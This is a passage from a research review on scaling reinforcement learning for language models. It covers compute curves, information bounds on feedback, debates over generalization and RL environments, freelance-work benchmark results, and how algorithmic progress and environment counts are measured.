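Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, ran the experiment that outsiders can't reconstruct from launch charts. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) training models on math problems with different RL recipes. Most runs used an 8-billion-parameter model and a public set of 53,000 problems, of which they held back 1,000 for testing. They fitted each run's pass rate $R_C$ on the held-back problems with an S-shaped curve:

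$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ the starting pass rate and $A$ the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it improves. Reaching nine-tenths of the gain takes three times as much compute as reaching half when $B = 2$, and nine times as much when $B = 1$. In the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

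| Choice | Effect on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different loss function from DAPO's | Higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling, and it passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute |
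| Generating answers continuously while training | Mostly faster |
| How the recipe averages losses and normalizes advantages | Mostly small changes in speed |
| 8 to 32 attempts per problem, with the total number fixed | Almost none |

The evidence on task selection is mixed. Khatri and colleagues list the order and selection of problems among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in one of their comparisons, permanently dropping problems once the model passed them 90% of the time also raised the ceiling. The loss function and arithmetic mattered less once the rest of the recipe was good, since undoing one choice at a time barely changed the ceiling.

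The information bound can't fully explain two of these results. Better arithmetic raised the ceiling without making the scores more informative, so the number of bits did not set the earlier recipe's ceiling. Longer answers spread each score over more tokens and slowed learning at first, as Ord's argument predicts, but they produced a better model in the end.

The study provides less evidence about whether tasks are scarce. Its formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, and more compute meant more passes over the same problems. The curve therefore shows how much a lab can gain from one set of tasks, but not whether the model, the training recipe or the tasks limit performance.

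### Studies from 2026

Later work supports the finding that RL improves predictably with compute, but makes the ceiling look less certain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two training runs with both the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then nearly doubled the compute. The two fits were almost identical over the original range. Beyond that range, the run on math alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on math and code leveled off as the S-curve predicts. Both forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for math. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling without a run long enough to reach it.

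Shen and colleagues trained small models to play chess, which let them vary pretraining and RL together without using much compute. Models with more pretraining improved faster during RL, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on math text showed the same pattern. We would expect this from the information argument, since a stronger base model passes more often and learns more from each score. The results still support using RL, because the best share of the budget to devote to it rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget for their 20-million-parameter chess model grew.

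In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained 63 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on math problems. Larger models generally learned more from the same compute, though the advantage grew more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. Reusing each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, which is evidence against a shortage of tasks, at least in math.

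Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reported that RL was still improving the model at a much larger scale. The model's pass rate on training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, and its accuracy on tasks it had not trained on also rose smoothly. This rules out the idea that RL had stalled by then, but it doesn't refute Ord, because a linear trend on that scale means that a lab has to keep multiplying the number of steps by the same factor to get equal gains. AI models kept improving through the rest of the year, but labs do not publish how much of the improvement came from RL compute and how much from better algorithms or tasks.

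### Few bits, well aimed

RL's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that it teaches very little. Thinking Machines counts 5.3 million rollouts in the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, each providing at most one bit of feedback. The total is less than a megabyte, but it was enough to raise the model's AIME score fivefold.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, accepts Ord's arithmetic but argues that it leaves out what the bits are about. Pretraining yields many bits, but most are about things like the exact wording of a web page, while an RL score is entirely about whether the model did the task. As evidence, the essay notes that RL can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, and that it works better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation gives the model a target at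 every token. Ord had already acknowledged that some information is worth much more than other information, and that this could greatly weaken the argument.

The essay still concedes that RL can only move a model a short distance from where it starts, and agrees with Patel that the model must already succeed some of the time for RL to work. Labs therefore use "mid-training", an extra round of next-token prediction on text that resembles the behavior they want, to bring the model close enough. If so, a lab that can't get RL started on a hard task may need better demonstrations before it needs another environment.

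A more informative score would also help. If a coding task has ten tests and the verifier reports how many passed, there are eleven possible scores. Such a score carries at most $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits, when all eleven results are equally likely. That is about 24 times as much as a pass/fail score carries at a 2% pass rate, but it is still very little for 100,000 tokens, and Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from partial credit. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that models which score intermediate reasoning also increase the computing power needed. And somebody has to define partial success and write a verifier that recognizes it, so this remedy for sparse feedback partly depends on environment-building labor, the input that is scarce according to the rival view.

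### Where the two views part

Both views start from the high cost of rollouts, from which Mechanize infers that labs should spend more on each task. The information bound suggests that this helps only up to a point. Replacing tasks that a model passes 2% of the time with ones it passes 30% of the time makes each score about six times as informative. Going from 30% to 50% adds only another 13%, and 50% is the maximum for a pass/fail score. To improve further, a lab has to shorten the rollouts, score them more finely, start from a stronger model or buy more compute. If environments are the limit instead, new tasks should keep producing gains at the same compute even when the old ones are still the right difficulty, because the new ones teach different things.

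The views also differ on what happens as tasks get longer. If tasks are scarce, a lab that obtains thousands of well-built month-long projects should make rapid progress on them. If feedback is scarce, progress per dollar should slow even with those projects, and labs with the most chips should have the advantage.

They also disagree about how broadly RL improves models. Barnett and colleagues expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt to unfamiliar work, as GPT-3 did. Ord suspects that because RL provides little information, it makes models very good at what labs train them on but produces fewer of the unplanned abilities that each larger round of pretraining used to bring.

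## The case that weak generalization is the underlying problem

An accountant who changes jobs learns the new employer's expense system in a few days, mostly by using it and asking colleagues. A language model may need to train on a copy of that system, with hundreds of practice tasks and verifiers. Some researchers and commentators think this difference is the real limit on AI progress. They argue that labs run short of environments because their models generalize too little from one task to the next, and that a better learner would make most environments unnecessary.

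Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, presents this as a dilemma: either models will soon learn on the job, and labs are wasting money by teaching them Excel and web browsing in advance, or they won't, and human-level AI isn't close. Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who had been checking slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook problem that a model could easily learn. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a job consists of hundreds of such small judgments, which change from day to day. He argues that building a separate training pipeline for each judgment would cost more than it saved, and that employers value human workers because they can learn the job without such pipelines.

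The dilemma leaves out labs that expect on-the-job learning in five years but can still profit from teaching common skills now, because teaching a skill once is cheaper than having the model relearn it for every customer. Patel accepts this argument for tools that nearly everyone uses, such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

Patel quotes *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra. Millidge likens buying expert-written examples and environments to a large-scale return of expert systems, programs most popular in the 1980s in which engineers encoded specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. These programs could work well in a narrow field, but every new field needed new rules. Today experts supply worked examples instead, and models learn behavior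 from them in training. Because models need so much of this material, Millidge concluded that they "still lack the critical core of learning" and moved his forecast for human-level AI slightly later.

The comparison is weakest on transfer between fields. Rules for diagnosing infections did not help a program that configured computers, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every task, so practice on one can help with another. How much it helps is disputed, and Millidge says he offers no detailed evidence.

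Patel also infers what labs believe from what they buy. He argues that a lab that expected to automate AI research soon, and to leave the rest to the automated researchers, would have no reason to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides. But labs also need revenue, and customers pay for slides, so the purchases are weak evidence of what labs expect. In an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that researchers also design RL training with benchmarks in mind because they want good results at launch. Combined with weak generalization, this could explain why models do better on tests than at work.

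### How much data a model needs

In June 2026, Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* compared how much language people and models learn from. Someone who takes in about 2,000 words an hour encounters around 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many.

One objection is that people inherit the results of billions of years of evolution. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the equivalent of a leading model's weights, which take up terabytes. Evolution also wouldn't explain why a model needs so much material for each additional skill after pretraining, when an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

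Another objection is that brains are simply larger, and larger models learn more from the same data. Patel tests this with the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which gives the prediction error $L$ of a model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is error that no model can remove, and the paper's fitted exponents are about 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$. If a lab has divided its computing power optimally between size and data, the size term is $\beta/\alpha$, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total error, so the lab could reach the same error with about 8.5 times less data ($1.82^{1/0.28}$). Patel rounds this to ten. Size alone therefore can't close a gap of 50,000, at least for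 this kind of model. The formula covers predicting text, though, and RL on office tasks may follow a different one.

Patel grants that labs can profitably teach models common white-collar tasks even if each takes a huge amount of practice, because a lab pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Weak generalization matters most for work that is rare, specific to one employer or always changing. Patel says that for this work, the labs are counting on automated AI researchers to discover a more efficient way of learning.

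### Whether RL adds abilities or sharpens old ones

Researchers have run experiments on the narrower question of whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do after pretraining. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts.

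With a large enough $k$, pass@k shows which problems are within a model's reach at all. An invented example with two problems shows how RL can raise the average score while reducing that reach:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in nearly everything they tested. For math, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by RL, mostly on two public sets of math problems. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models passed them on all six benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model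 solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. Coding and visual math problems gave similar results. In a training run of their own, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts might get a math answer right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had solved 25 that it usually failed, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Luck is even less likely to explain the coding results, because a guessed program is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests.

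They also tested a model trained to imitate solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and it beat its base model at every number of attempts. A small model can therefore learn new abilities from a teacher, but these RL runs did not produce any.

A month later, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported an opposing result in *ProRL* (May 2025). They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles, and found that it could solve some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond its base, in this case by using a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. That would fit how group scoring works, since practice on easier problems may raise the pass rate on a hard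 one above zero.

These results are compatible if short training on a narrow set of problems makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and longer training on varied problems teaches it new abilities. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with more RL would eventually surpass the base model. When they raised rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, the trained model improved slightly, but not enough to overtake the base model. They suggested that the models might lack good ways to explore, or experience of acting in an environment over many turns. If the models lack that experience, the finding supports building more environments.

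The distinction between adding abilities and sharpening them also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. If a task has 30 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will finish about one attempt in a billion, and no realistic number of attempts would reveal the ability. If RL raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will finish about 21% of its attempts. RL has only sharpened the individual steps, but users would say the model had learned to do something new.

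Pass@k is also an indirect test of whether weak generalization is the underlying problem. RL could give a model new abilities in math that don't carry over to bookkeeping. It could also make the model more reliable at a general skill, such as checking its own work, which would help on almost every task.

### From simulated work to real work

Patel set out the labs' case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). Like the founders of Mechanize, the labs expect training across thousands of environments to produce adaptable models, because it teaches general habits such as recovering from errors and continuing through weeks of ambiguous work. The model would then learn what it needs to know about a particular company by reading and trying things within one long session, with no change to its weights.

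Patel is most doubtful about work that labs can't replay. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same coding task in identical containers, but Amazon would block a thousand bots that tried to make the same purchase. He thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though a program can easily check whether an order went through. Labs can copy websites, but they can't copy the world so that a model can try a thousand times to start a business or win an election, and a single attempt may take years to produce a result.

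Roboticists call the loss of performance between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, applies the idea to office work. The startup Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the skill transferred to the real robot without changes. Hammering a nail is much harder to simulate, because if the simulated forces between hand and hammer are slightly wrong, the robot can learn a technique that fails in reality. Lee compares programming and math to walking, since code follows the same rules in training as in use, and a program can check a formal proof. He considers most white-collar work closer to hammering because it depends on how other people react.

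This makes the diagnosis more serious. Labs can pay for environments that are merely expensive, but if nobody can build a faithful environment for some kind of work, a model has to learn that work by generalizing from other work or by learning on the job. Patel now sees a way to combine the two, in which RL in simulated environments makes a model competent enough to be worth deploying, and the model then learns from real assignments. This view is more favorable to environments than his December essay, which presented them as either pointless or a sign that human-level AI was far off.

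In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, from September 2026, Patel asked three people who train models to suppose that superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036, and to name the most likely technical reason. The three were Millidge, John Schulman (chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI) and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten.

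Millidge described a scenario in which models become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or environment but never generalize much beyond that, so a sim-to-real gap keeps blocking their use. He called this outcome unlikely, because "we do actually see this kind of generalization even from RL in practice already." He was more optimistic here than in his 2025 essay. Schulman agreed with the scenario and emphasized judgment. He said that each new model impresses people for about a month, until they run into its weak points, and that a model that writes far more code than a person still doesn't make a researcher 100 times more productive. O'Neill answered that the current recipe, a transformer with RL and ever more environments, might be far from the best possible learner.

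The question called for pessimistic scenarios, so the answers aren't forecasts. Millidge gave no measurements with his remark, but it is still useful as testimony from someone who trains models and had earlier taken the need for environments as a bad sign.

### Evidence from freelance projects

The best public evidence on paid work outside programming comes from the benchmark introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It has 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architectural plans, product designs, animated advertisements and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work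 is at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Date | Model | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects, out of 240 |
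|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some of the rise comes from better setups. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticized drafts until they were good enough or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. But the two Claude models in that round had otherwise similar setups, and the newer one scored almost twice as high. An increase from 6 projects to 99 in 13 months is hard to reconcile with any version of the diagnosis in which models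 stay poor at paid work outside programming and math.

The rise in the score is easier to reconcile with the diagnosis itself, because the score can rise for more than one reason. Models may be applying general skills to unfamiliar projects, or labs may have bought environments for design software, video editing and spreadsheets and trained on work that closely resembles the projects. Labs don't publish lists of their training tasks, so outsiders can't tell how unfamiliar a given project was. Larger pretraining runs could also have raised the score without any contribution from RL.

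The pattern of failures doesn't settle the question either. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did not succeed less often on projects that took people longer. They still failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, while finishing some hours-long coding and art projects in minutes. This unevenness could arise because models do well on the kinds of work they have practiced, or because they generalize well but are bad at hearing music or following a fast-moving game.

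The index also leaves out much of what Patel means by a job. Each project comes with a written brief and the necessary files, so an agent never has to learn over several months how a particular company works. To separate generalization from practice, a lab would have to keep whole trades, such as architecture or audio editing, out of its training and then check whether scores on projects in those trades rose as much as scores on the other projects.

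## The case that better environments are already part of the trend

Labs were already buying better environments while scores on freelance projects and other tests climbed, so those purchases may explain part of the climb. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, used this point in September 2025 to argue that better environments will probably account for a good deal of future progress, but will keep it going at its usual pace rather than speed it up.

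### An advance that the trend already assumes

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt responds to a prediction he had heard that capabilities would jump once labs could get enough decent RL environments. The reasoning was that labs had scaled up computing power but had run it on poor environments because they couldn't get enough decent ones quickly. Greenblatt replies that labs had been improving their environments all along, and that this probably drove a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. He describes the improvements as "already priced into the existing trend", so anyone who extends the trend from those years is already assuming that environments will keep getting better.

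The trend he cares about most is in software engineering. METR, which tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In September 2025, extending the trend implied that within three years models would complete half of the month-long tasks that are self-contained and easy to check, so progress would be fast even if it only stayed on trend.

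Greenblatt argues that a steady exponential is the sum of many hard-won advances. The people working on each advance see it as a big deal and expect it to break the trend, but without it progress would have slowed. He counts perhaps two massive breaks in about 20 years: large-scale deep learning, which began with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and, less certainly, generative pretraining, which began with GPT-1. He thinks RL and reasoning models probably pushed progress in 2025 somewhat above trend, but not on that scale. Two cases are too few to estimate a base rate precisely, and Greenblatt would accept anything from one break every seven years to one every 20. He doesn't rule out that better environments will cause the next one.

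A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* imagined a dataset of all 150,000 games on the Steam store, each with a yes-or-no check on whether the model had beaten the game. The commenter predicted that training on it would produce a sudden leap like the one that followed the first proper use of RL on math.

### Late starts, botched runs and better verification

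Even if labs began to take environment quality seriously too recently for it to contribute to the gains of 2024 and 2025, Greenblatt argues that they must divert the effort from other work. If a lab moves a tenth of its research effort to environments, and that effort achieves 50% more there than it did before, the lab's total output rises by only 5%, because it gives up the work those people were doing. Labs shift their priorities like this all the time, and the trend already includes the resulting gains.

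The argument that better environments are already part of the trend fails if environments are a far better use of a lab's resources than anything else. Greenblatt saw little public evidence of this. In its case for expensive tasks, Mechanize assumes steep returns to quality but doesn't measure them.

Another objection is that labs have been botching their largest training runs and will leap ahead once they stop. Greenblatt agrees that labs botch these runs, but he thinks they always will, because by the time they learn to train well at one scale they are already moving to a larger one. He also argues that fixing the mistakes should be worth no more than a fourfold increase in computing power, since a lab that couldn't manage a run could train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved the problems. He equates a fourfold increase with about half a year of progress. By the same conversion,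 better environments would have to be worth a 16-fold increase, on top of the improvement the trend already assumes, to put the field a year ahead.

Others pointed to verification, because OpenAI had reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, reportedly thanks to an internal advance in checking answers. Greenblatt guessed that the advance was real but worth less than three months of progress in software engineering. A better way to check written proofs may not help with checking code, and Google DeepMind had done about as well at the Olympiad, probably without the same method. Greenblatt also doubted that models would soon build good environments largely by themselves.

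### What happened in 2026

Greenblatt soon revised his forecast of the pace of AI progress in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, and now expects it to be a decent amount faster. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. He raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

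He was most wrong about software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. He had expected models' time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. By March 2026 he put the ratio at around 20 and thought well over 100 was plausible.

The forecast failed, but that is weaker evidence against the argument about environments. Greenblatt did raise his opinion of how well RL works. The other causes he names are a large increase in training compute, probably mostly for pretraining, and better scaffolding, the software that directs a model through a long job. Tasks that are easy to check also help a model in two ways. Labs can train on them, and the finished model can write its own tests and keep fixing its work until they pass, which requires no environment from the lab. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* thought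 the longest tasks went well mainly because they are easy to split up and delegate.

In April 2026, Greenblatt attributed much of the improvement in the next models from Anthropic and OpenAI to pretraining (*My picture of the present in AI*, Redwood Research). Later data from OpenAI fit this. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes the prediction error of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the models before they went through RL, so better RL environments don't directly explain the faster decline.

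The data from 2024 show a larger speedup than Greenblatt's "somewhat above trend" suggests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks, and finds that it began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that labs turned to reasoning models and RL. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in November 2026 that the 2024 speedup came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling in their rate of improvement only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same speedup from RL, but later.

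If so, a late start can matter a lot to a single lab, even though the industry's leading edge did not speed up twice. But the cause of Anthropic's acceleration is in dispute. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) reports METR's assessment that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), METR credited 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half once the growth in computing power for experiments is counted. Outsiders can't easily check either figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

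### What "algorithmic progress" measures

Environments are hard to find in the trend because the usual accounts of AI progress have no line for them. Researchers typically divide progress into growth in training compute and a remainder, which they call algorithmic progress. They express the remainder as a multiplier $m$, the factor by which better methods reduce the compute $C$ needed to reach a given capability:

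$$\text{effective compute} = m \times C$$

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a lab would probably calculate the multiplier $m$. The lab trains one model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. It estimates from the scaling curve of its 2025 methods that they would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the new model. The multiplier is therefore $10^{26} / (3 \times 10^{25})$, or about 3.3.

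The 3.3 includes every change between the two models except the quantity of compute. If the lab had kept its algorithms and only replaced buggy verifiers with sound ones, it would still record the gain as algorithmic progress. Khatri and colleagues also found that RL on a fixed set of problems approaches a performance ceiling. If the ceiling for the 2025 tasks is below the 2026 model's score, no amount of compute would close the gap, and $m$ would be undefined.

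### Millidge's claim and the problem of the yardstick

Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that the remainder has been growing about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be nearly a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two networks are not very different in design, so part of the gain must come from something other than design.

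Millidge proposed in August 2025 that much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from data. He compared Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, which performs far worse despite a nearly identical architecture and training setup. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to what the benchmarks test. He therefore wants forecasters to count compute, algorithms and data separately, with RL environments included in data. He considers the switch to RLVR a true algorithmic advance, but says it depends vitally on datasets. Ho finds the argument fairly persuasive, particularly because capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute.

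Whether this argument holds for a particular estimate depends on how the estimate measures capability. Ho's best-known figure, a threefold yearly gain, covers 2012 to 2023 and is based on models' prediction error on text. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better training data barely lowers the error on a fixed text, although it can greatly improve benchmark scores. If he is right, better data can't explain the threefold figure. Hans Gundlach and colleagues attribute it instead to the transformer and to a 2022 correction in how labs balance model size against data, both of which save more compute the larger the model is. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute rose 30-fold.

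An author of that study replied to Byrnes that RL was an important contributor but lay outside the study's scope, which ends in 2023. The objection therefore limits Millidge's claim only for the earlier period, and the claim could still hold for the years in which labs bought environments. Benchmark-based estimates from those years are higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts the yearly gain at about sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025 with post-training included. Some of the increase may come from the method, since MIRI tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability instead of the most capable model.

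### Crossing old recipes with new data

Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute to see where the gains come from. In September 2026, Patel and collaborators published a close version of that experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public dataset, then trained the combinations from scratch. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked by Reddit users, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

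With a budget of $10^{19}$ operations, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Byrnes also estimates that data contributed more than learning algorithms. Training a model as good as GPT-2 became about 600 times cheaper in seven years, and he roughly guesses that data accounts for a factor of 8, learning algorithms for a factor of 5, and hardware and software optimization for the rest.

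Patel and his collaborators describe the two gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, the gains overlap more than this suggests. If they were independent, factors of 12 and 3.7 would multiply to 44, but changing both produced a measured gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. A lab that already had the 2025 data would have saved only about another 20% of its compute by adopting the 2025 recipe.

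The models were also tiny. A frontier run of $10^{26}$ operations uses ten million times as much compute as the largest run in the experiment. Careful filtering helps small models most because they have little spare capacity, while many improvements in model design matter mainly because they make very large runs possible. The experiment therefore probably understates what design contributes at the frontier. One reader objected that the comparison should have measured prediction error, which would presumably have shown a smaller contribution from data.

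The result is good evidence that data can account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, at least at small scale. It is only an analogy for environments, because every dataset was pretraining text and the experiment included no RL tasks, synthetic data or expert-written examples. Patel still holds a stronger view about the present. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he told Greenblatt that human expert data underlies most of today's progress.

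### Kaplan's statement

In the most direct statement from a leading lab, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote on December 4 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that this total includes RL, so the gains did not come from a large uncounted RL stage.

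If Kaplan uses "algorithmic progress" in the usual sense, to mean the gains that more compute doesn't explain, it includes better environments. His figures show that much of this progress can come after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining error than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The comparisons are approximate because the evaluation setups differed. They also don't separate the effect of better environments from the effects of better RL algorithms and more RL compute.

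Greenblatt instead counts spending more on data separately from algorithmic progress, which he estimated in April 2026 at perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress. Under that split, a lab makes algorithmic progress when it learns to build equally good tasks for half the money, but not when it doubles its task budget. In 2025 he expected that learning to build tasks more cheaply might matter more for environment quality than bigger budgets. He also expected such improvements to carry over less well to models several years later than other algorithmic progress does, so labs may have to make some of them again as their models outgrow the tasks.

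## How many tasks and environments exist

Public counts of RL environments range from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands, and one team had more than two million tasks available for a single model. Much of this spread exists because developers define an environment differently, so the totals alone don't show whether the supply is small.

### Environments, tasks and useful tasks

OpenEnv, an open-source project for sharing environments, lists 37 entries in its catalog, *Environments*. A 5×5 grid world and a 3D driving simulator each count as one entry. So do a set of 1,000 simulated tool-use environments with 10,000 tasks and the suite of 400 problem generators by Zeng and colleagues. Counting the contents of those last two entries separately brings the total to 1,435 environments. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Will Brown of Prime Intellect also uses the term broadly, calling all of SWE-bench,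 a benchmark with more than 2,000 software bugs, an environment.

The same problem arises within a single collection. *OriGent* (Cui, Zhou and Zhuo, 2026) describes 18,257 training tasks in which a model repairs chip designs and the software around them. The tasks come from 90 code repositories, which need 152 different sets of compilers, simulators and libraries because old versions of a project often won't build with current tools. Each task also has its own prepared container, so the collection could be counted as 90, 152 or 18,257 environments. Cui and colleagues considered 8,199 of the tasks for RL and judged 2,163 of those informative enough to train on.

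*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separately counts distinct tasks, distinct environments and the average number of rollouts for each pairing of the two. One task, such as finding the cheapest hotel room, can run on several imitation booking sites. With five sites and eight rollouts per pairing, a model makes 4,000 attempts at only 100 distinct tasks.

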